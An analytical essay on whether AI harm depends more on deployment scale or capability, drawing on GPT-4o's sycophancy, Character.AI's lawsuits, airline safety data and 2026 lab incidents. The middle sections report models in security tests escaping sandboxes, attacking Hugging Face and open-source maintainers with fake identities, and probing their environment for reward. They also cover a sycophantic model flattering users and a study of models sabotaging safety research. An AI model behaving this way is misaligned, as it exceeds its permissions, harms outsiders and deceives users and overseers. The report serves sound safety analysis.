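OpenAI trains such a model first on good answers and then on answers the model writes itself. Several reward signals score each of these answers for qualities such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

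An example with invented scores shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while user approval scores the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. Each change moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
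| One | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Two | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Three | 6.2 | 7.4 |

A team that tested each change separately would see the honest answer win comfortably every time. With all three changes, training would favour flattery.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good. The small number of users who then tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

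A trial with more users would probably not have helped, because the trial measured approval and people often approve of flattery. Suppose 70% of users like the old version and 73% like the new one, but 1% take bad advice from the new one while enjoying the conversation. The trial would record a three-point gain and no harm.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but nobody knows how many of them the update harmed.

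### What OpenAI admitted and what critics inferred

In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not disclose the testers' unease until its second account, on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison had found the first account thin but compared the second to a good report on an outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI has admitted to a flawed training signal, a missing test and a launch despite doubts among its own experts. It did not mention revenue, competitors or a deadline in either account.

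Critics suggested a financial motive for sycophancy: flattery may keep people coming back to ChatGPT, and people who use it more are more likely to pay for it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings, which gives this theory some support. But sycophancy can also arise without this motive, and a volunteer who trained a model on friends' ratings could get the same result. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them instead of giving better answers.

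The best evidence of commercial influence is the decision to launch the update, because OpenAI let users' preferences outweigh its experts' doubts. A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to do that, but so does any developer who wants to make something people like. OpenAI was willing to withdraw the update, but withdrawal was also fairly easy, since the old version was ready and users were complaining loudly. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

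### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.ai, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families alleged that the company's bots had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report. Because these cases were settled, they did not establish whether the bots caused the deaths or injuries.

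Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm by a chatbot that month. In October a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Their filing was only a notice to the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If the allegation is true, Character.AI ignored warnings, but proving that would require evidence of what its managers knew and when.

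The company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it announced that by 25 November it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots, though they could still create one-off stories and videos. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Fortune (2025) that this was a "good first step", but that the features that foster emotional dependence remained, for adults as well as children. The year's delay may reflect reluctance to withdraw a popular product. But Bloomberg Government reported in 2025 that the ban came after lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, so the threat of liability may have made the product safer.

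Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from its chief executive's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media:

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Subscriptions, at their peak | 2.8 |
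| All revenue, at its peak | 5.3 |
| Losses, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Even Character.AI's peak revenue would not have covered an average month of computing in 2026. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs also rose with every conversation. Longer chats therefore increased the company's losses unless they led people to subscribe or see advertisements, which the app did not show until mid-2025. Before then, Character.AI probably did not profit directly from each extra hour a teenager spent with a bot. But a company that depends on investors' money may still want a devoted audience, because that audience is much of what it can sell. In court, Character.AI described its own as "a large and engaged user base".

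The company also cut staff to save money, and many other employees left because they doubted that it would survive. Nobody has published how many of the departing employees worked on safety. Legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without them. The product stayed on the market at first, and Egypt Independent reports that the company planned to keep the platform running while it looked for a buyer and to wind it down only if no sale went through.

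### Airline profits and accidents

Nobody has compared harm per conversation at AI companies under different financial pressure, but economists have compared accidents per flight. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. In simplified form, her model was

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × profit margin + other factors)

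where exp is the exponential function and b measures how the accident rate changes with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin prevents an accident from lowering the profits that are supposed to explain it. The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience and whether it operated in Alaska, where accidents were much more common.

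Rose estimated b at −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise and, by the usual statistical standard, consistent with no effect. Good management might also explain the association, by making airlines both safer and more profitable. But when Rose compared each airline's better years only with its own worse years, the estimated effect was larger and more precise, which supports the view that profitability itself affected safety.

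The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest airlines, although she could not rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes. She suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. Her study did not measure spending on maintenance or training, so it can't show what the less profitable airlines did differently.

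These results are about low profits, not high revenue. They also suggest that finances matter less than reach for total harm. In Rose's model, an airline that doubles its flights doubles its expected accidents, whereas a typical fall in its margin raises them by only about 8%. (She assumed the first relationship and estimated the second.)

A later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the link with low profits. BYU, his university, reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The likelihood fell 7% for each 10% deviation from the target in either direction, so an airline far below its target was safer than one that had nearly reached it. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, but small savings would be most tempting when they could determine whether the airline reached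 it. Both studies could be right, because Madsen measured performance relative to an airline's target and Rose measured the profit margin itself.

The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, which increased competition. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no overall decline in safety afterwards, and weak evidence that accident rates had improved on the earlier trend.

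### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline statistics can show a pattern but not what managers were thinking. Congressional investigators learned much more about managers' thinking when they examined two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. They obtained about 600,000 pages of records, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports their findings.

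Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which affected its stability in some conditions. It added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

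The committee concluded that competition with Airbus's A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Several documents connect that pressure with particular decisions:

- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money.
- In 2013 managers rejected a backup indicator of airspeed because of its cost, and because it might have forced airlines to train pilots in simulators.
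- Also in 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. Minutes of their meeting warned that calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

A warning from inside the factory is weaker evidence about the crashes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. When they met, Pierson said the military would halt production over such problems. By his account, the programme head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Production continued to rise. But Pierson was concerned about how Boeing built the aircraft, whereas the committee mainly blamed their design, wrong assumptions about pilots, and failures by managers and the regulator.

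The evidence of motive is much better here than for either AI company, because some of Boeing's records include the reasons for its decisions. However, the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they investigated one manufacturer because its planes had crashed. Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable pair of accidents. Production pressure was also only one of the committee's five themes, which included concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator, so readers can't tell from the report how much of the harm came from the pressure alone.

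### How revenue can make a product safer

A company with customers can monitor its product and withdraw a faulty version everywhere, as OpenAI did in about a day. A hobbyist can't do this once others have copied the tool. Mirai's author could not recall its code after he published it, and nobody can force every owner of an OpenClaw agent to update it. But a company's control helps only if the company is willing to use it. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX more than four months after its first crash and three days after its second.

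Poor safety can also lose companies money. Rose notes that an airline with a good safety record may pay less for insurance and charge higher fares. This incentive works only if customers can judge safety, but the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it.

Lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent harm, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and a safety team that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance. The team would prevent $5 million of damage a year on average, so a company that could pay for all the damage would save money by hiring it. But a company worth $60 million can lose at most $60 million, so halving the chance would save its owners only 1% of that, or $600,000 a year on average, which is less than the team costs.

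Financial weakness may be more dangerous than profit. Character.AI reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million, so it had little left to compensate anyone. Boeing is a counterexample, since it was highly profitable while it developed the MAX. Its managers were under pressure because they feared losing sales to Airbus.

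### How far has anyone shown cause?

Rose's comparison of each airline with itself over time is good evidence that money affects safety, at least at smaller airlines, and Boeing's records show managers giving up safety measures to cut costs. The evidence for AI is much weaker. OpenAI admitted to poor judgement but not to a financial motive, and the most serious claims about Character.AI remain allegations. Financial pressure can also come from something other than sales, as with Robodebt, which was an attempt to save public money. Developers also sometimes hold back models that they could sell.

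Character.AI's introduction of advertisements is hard to use as a test of whether revenue from each conversation makes a chatbot more harmful. If it does, harm per conversation should have risen after mid-2025. But within months the company also restricted minors, and around the same period it moved to cheaper models, so a change in harm could have had several causes. The effect of advertisements would be much easier to isolate if a company introduced them in some countries before others, with the same model everywhere. Researchers would need the company's records of harmful conversations, though, and a company under financial pressure has little reason to share them.

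## When does capability matter more than deployment?

Pressure to earn revenue can lead a company to release a model too soon, but a model can also do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. This is the basis for the most serious objection to the claim that scale and dependence predict harm better than capability does.

### What the records leave out

Most recorded incidents involve systems that could not have done great harm alone. A benefits formula hurts people only if a government enforces it, and a face matcher hurts them only if police act on its results. Reach and authority were bound to look important in these incidents because the software could do nothing without them. A model that can plan, write code and break into computers needs much less help to do harm, so records of weaker systems may be a poor guide to its risks.

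Suppose every system that scores below 80 on some test of capability causes $1,000 of harm a year, and every system above 80 causes $1 million. If all the systems on record score between 20 and 70, researchers will find no correlation between capability and harm, however carefully they measure both. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Hoffmann's conclusion that the correlation is weak may therefore not hold for the more capable systems that could cause the most harm, even if it is right about the systems she studied.

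The objection also has a weakness, because its supporters can repeat it after any number of safe years by saying that the danger begins just above the current level of capability. It becomes more convincing if they predict something observable before a disaster, such as attacks on outsiders by capable models that almost nobody uses. Three organisations reported such attacks in 2026.

### The test incidents of 2026

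On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

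AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and found no resulting harm. It then began tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the model had not escaped from anything. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had seemed unnecessary. These choices made the behaviour more likely, but AISI warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on alert people.

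Every model in the exercise had the same few users, so differences between models can't be due to reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. But the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

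The models' tendencies mattered as well as their capabilities. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

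OpenAI had a more serious incident the same month. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how models in internal security tests escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained limited private data and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. An internal research model carried out most of these actions. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first disclosure of 21 July that it had never intended to release that model. It also reported that the models had used four accounts on other companies' services.

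OpenAI restricted access to the model and paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

The incident also shows a disadvantage of having few users, which is that a model inside a laboratory has no customers to report problems. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. In 2025, by contrast, the company began to withdraw its sycophantic update within three days of finishing the release, while users complained loudly.

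Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude entered real organisations' systems during security tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. It later came across the fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

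This is one of the few counts of AI incidents that come with a measure of exposure. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while AISI saw unsanctioned actions in one run in twelve. The two organisations counted different things, and AISI's exercise was unusually hard, with faulty instructions that sometimes made it look impossible. Still, a gap that large means no single rate describes how often capable models overstep their limits.

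In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from tests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still studying the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

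### How far do these incidents support the objection?

None of these incidents required a commercial launch, so a rule based only on the number of customers would have missed all of them. The targets also didn't have to use the model or depend on it, which is strong evidence that a system with few users can affect people who don't use it.

The evidence that capability leads to greater harm is weaker, because the known harm from the test incidents was small. These incidents are better evidence of what could happen than of what usually happens. Robodebt and the CrowdStrike outage did far more harm, and neither involved an advanced model.

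The damage from a successful attack would also have depended on how much other people relied on the target. Malicious code in an open-source project matters because other people build on the project, as they did on Log4j, and an attack on Hugging Face matters because so many developers keep their work there. A highly capable model can therefore cause harm through ordinary software that people rely on, even if the model has no users of its own.

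The setting also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during the same kind of test. Adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The model was equally capable either way, so in this case the commercial product was much safer per use than the private experiment. OpenAI also concluded that its monitoring as of late August, which it had improved since the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

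### Attackers with capable tools

A capable model with few users can also do harm if one of them is an attacker. On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate matching the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

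Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. But the attacks were faster, more numerous, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software, originally intended for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than attackers' goals.

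Lower costs can cause a sudden increase in attempted break-ins even if the method stays the same. Suppose a break-in brings a criminal $20,000 and one attempt in 100 succeeds, so each attempt is worth $200 on average. If an attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, nobody will bother. If an agent can do the same work for $20, each attempt makes an average profit of $180. With 50,000 such targets, attempts could go from none to 50,000, and successful break-ins from none to about 500.

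The agent in this example is worth using only if it brings in more than it costs to run. If it succeeded once in 2,000 attempts, it would bring in an average of $10 per attempt and cost $20. If it succeeded four times as often, it would bring in $40 and make a profit. A modest gain in capability can therefore lead criminals to use an agent much more, just as it may attract more customers to a commercial product. An observer who counted only attacks would attribute all the resulting harm to scale.

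In December the agency put much more emphasis on capability. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models, the most advanced ones, changes the risk for every organisation. This is compatible with the agency's November statement, which described attacks that had already happened, many of them with cheaper models. If the strongest models become as easy to obtain as the cheaper ones, the autumn attacks will be a poor guide to later ones.

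### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best experiment on whether a capable model makes an ordinary person dangerous found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

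Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models had done well on written biology tests, so the trial supports the view that test scores can overstate how much a model helps in practice.

But the trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because few people in either group succeeded. If access to AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group also got further at almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

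That range matters much more for catastrophic harm than for ordinary harm, because an effect too small to show up in a laboratory trial could still kill many people. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people, or an average of 100 deaths a year. Hong and colleagues did not test whether the trial's ratio applies to a whole attack, but if it did, the average would rise to 140, with a plausible range of 74 to 262.

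The models are also old. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants mainly used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last few weeks. By December 2026, developers had moved on to GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and people had had another year to learn to use these tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. It is still useful evidence against the idea that a model with a high test score automatically makes novices dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much help a novice would get today.

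### A model that helps to build its successor

Internal deployment, when a developer's own staff use a model, can have large effects even with only a few hundred users. Staff may ask the model to write training code, design tests or run experiments, which gives it access to systems that few customers could reach. Its work can also shape models that many more people will use. In its report on the July tests, AISI noted that harm may arise from agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting".

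Suppose 200 researchers use a model to prepare its successor, and a mistake in the model's work gives the successor a fault that produces one harmful answer in every million. If the successor answers a billion questions a day, it gives 1,000 harmful answers daily. Counting only the first model's 200 users would miss this harm. Much of the harm still depends on the successor's release, so internal deployment can delay when reach matters without making it unimportant. By then, the fault may be difficult to trace to its source.

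Capability can also matter without any customers, because a model can speed up its developer's own research. If a company takes 12 months to build each new generation of models, four generations take 48 months. If each new model lets staff build the next one 1.5 times as fast, the four take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, or about 29 in total. Progress may slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. But if it doesn't, the company will have much more capable models long before outsiders have any experience of them, and possibly before its own safety staff have caught up.

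A model could also damage its successor on purpose. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring about those four, but Anthropic has since replaced two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, with more capable models. The study also looked for deliberate sabotage rather than mistakes like the one in the example above.

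OpenAI's incident offers some evidence of how a fault could pass through training. The company reviewed an earlier stage of the internal model's training and found that agents had increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them. Training had rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the finished model more likely to do the same in the July tests. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody has shown that they altered another model, but they had far more access to the company's research systems than a member of the public using ChatGPT would.

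### When the ranking changes

The harm a system does depends on its reach and on the average loss per use, which is the chance of failure times the damage. Whichever of these varies more from system to system predicts harm better. Capability therefore matters more than deployment when it changes the average loss per use by more than reach varies.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about train tickets. A wrong answer costs someone at most $100, and for simplicity, assume it always costs exactly $100. One model is wrong once in 100 uses, and a more capable one is wrong once in 1,000.

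| Uses per year | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 10 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Changing the model alters the expected harm tenfold, while changing the reach alters it ten-thousandfold. The better model is also safer. Each mistake can do only a little damage, so large harm requires many mistakes.

Suppose an agent that tests computer systems for weaknesses has a one in a billion chance per use of attacking something it shouldn't, whichever of two models it runs on. The less capable model can do at most $100,000 of damage in such an attack, while the more capable one could disable a country's payment systems, at a cost of $100 billion.

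| Uses per year | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| 10 million | $1,000 | $1 billion |

Reach still changes the expected harm by a factor of 10,000, but capability now changes it by a factor of a million. The more capable model with 1,000 uses therefore has a hundred times the expected harm of the less capable one with 10 million. A regulator who ranked these systems by number of uses would put the less dangerous one first.

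The result assumes that the better model can do a million times as much damage. If it could do only 1,000 times as much, reach would matter more in the second case too. So the disagreement is largely about the most damage a system can do, which depends on more than capability. A simple program that controls the gates of a dam can cause a catastrophe because its operator has given it that power. A very capable model with no internet access and no authority may be unable to, as long as the barriers around it hold. Self-spreading programs such as Mirai increased the damage they could do by reaching machines whose owners had never chosen to run them.

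Records of past use can't easily rule out the second case. When an event has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence that its chance per trial is below 3/n. Even if all 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts were relevant trials and the search missed nothing, a catastrophe could still have a chance of up to about one in 160 million per use, six times the rate in the example. At $100 billion per catastrophe, the expected loss would be more than $600 per use. Most of the transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to do such damage, so the record can't rule out even higher rates.

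Limiting the number of users also protects people less when a single event would be irreversible and is not very unlikely. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an event, 10,000 uses make it almost certain. Cutting use by 90%, to 1,000, still leaves a 63% chance. A safeguard that made each use a thousand times less likely to cause the event would reduce the chance to about 1%, even with 10,000 uses.

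## Does limiting how widely a system is used reduce harm?

Limiting the number of users gives little protection against a single irreversible disaster, but most failures are smaller than that, and people can undo many of them. Developers and regulators can restrict a system in five main ways:

- Gradual rollout, or staged release: a few users get the system first, and the developer widens access as it finds and fixes problems.
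- A restricted group: only selected people or organisations may use it.
- Barred uses or places: anyone may use it, but not for certain tasks or in certain settings.
- Usage caps: each user or agent may do only so much in a given time.
- Withdrawal: the developer takes the system away from people who already have it.

People who lose access to a system usually turn to something else. A programmer switches to another model, and a passenger who can't get a driverless taxi drives her own car. People who had come to rely on the system also lose something. The benefit of a limit is therefore

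harm prevented = harm from the blocked uses − harm from what people use instead − losses of those who relied on the system

The last two terms are easy to forget, and in several of the cases from 2026 they were large.

### What can a small trial detect?

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of all uses. The chance that n independent uses all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a trial needs about 3/p uses to have a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once.

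The table compares a trial by 1,000 testers, who each use the system 20 times a day, with a public service used a billion times a day.

| Frequency of the fault | Uses needed | Time the testers need | Occurrences per day in the public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 days | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 150 days | 1,000 |
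| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 411 years | 1 |

A team that tests a system for a month will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million uses. If the public service then handles a billion uses on its first day, the fault will occur about a thousand times.

A gradual rollout reduces the number of failures that happen while the company reacts, although finding a fault still takes the same number of uses. Suppose the company needs two days after the first failure to notice it and switch the new version off. If everyone has the new version, the one-in-a-million fault occurs about 2,000 more times in those two days. If only 0.1% of uses go to the new version, it occurs about two more times. But the company then has to wait about three days, rather than about four minutes, for a 95% chance that the fault appears at all.

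A small trial catches a failure only if somebody recognises it. If people report one failure in 100, the trial needs 300 million uses, which would take 300 days at 0.1% of traffic. Some failures please the user, as GPT-4o's flattery did, and others take months to do visible damage. A small trial may also never create the conditions that trigger a fault. Microsoft spent weeks rolling out the change that later stopped its email service, but the defect appeared only when high traffic coincided with missing servers.

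Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers of light driverless vehicles in California must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before moving to the next. If a car covers that distance without a certain kind of failure, its maker can be 95% confident only that the failure happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, 5,500 times as far, to demonstrate that it was as safe as human drivers. California's required testing can therefore reveal common failures, but rare ones would be discovered later, on public roads.

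### GPT-2, released in four sizes

Staged release became a familiar idea in AI in 2019, when OpenAI used it for GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. In February, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Anyone could download each version once it was released, so OpenAI was limiting the capability of the publicly available model rather than the number of people who had it.

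OpenAI and several universities used the nine months for research. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model. The small difference suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but thought this too unreliable to use alone. The company found no strong evidence of misuse.

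OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little harm. Two Brown University graduates built and published a model of the same size in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released its own, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The lack of misuse before November is weak evidence that the limit worked, since misuse did not become a serious problem afterward either. OpenAI mostly gained knowledge, because each smaller model gave a preview of the next. It needed that knowledge before each release because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

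### Keeping Waymo off the freeway

Waymo tested its driverless taxis on California's freeways for years before it began offering public rides there in November 2025. In April and May 2026, the cars drove into closed freeway work zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, filed a recall in June to update the software of nearly 4,000 cars, and returned to the freeways later that year.

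On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

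A test fleet could have missed the problem because it occurred in roughly one in 15,000 freeway rides. That estimate starts from Waymo's statement to CBS News that it gave more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. If it gave two million in April and May, and a tenth of them used a freeway, which is my guess, the 13 incidents occurred over about 200,000 freeway rides. At that rate, a trial would need about 46,000 freeway rides for a 95% chance of seeing one incident, and many test drives may never have passed a closed lane. But once the fault was in the fleet, every car had it, which is probably why three of them made the same mistake at the same closure.

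The limit is well targeted because it covers the roads where the cars failed and leaves the taxis running on city streets. It also came early, since Waymo says nobody was hurt or hit in the Highway 101 incident. But the spring pause stopped the incidents only while it lasted, and the software update that followed did not fix the problem. The department now wants proof that the cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for doing so.

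Whether the ban reduces injuries overall depends on how the passengers travel instead. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, moving passengers back into ordinary cars could hurt more people than it protects. But most of the miles behind the claim were probably on city streets, because the public freeway rides were so recent. The overall crash rate can also be low even if the cars seriously endanger the few people who work on foot beside fast traffic.

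A ban of this kind can also last only an hour. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials order a company's driverless cars to leave an area, such as the streets around a fire, within two minutes.

### Giving defenders a head start

The state had no reason to choose among Waymo's passengers because they were not the source of danger, but it matters a great deal who uses a model that can find software flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally. Instead, it gave access to a group of technology companies and more than 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability before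 long. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supports the restriction.

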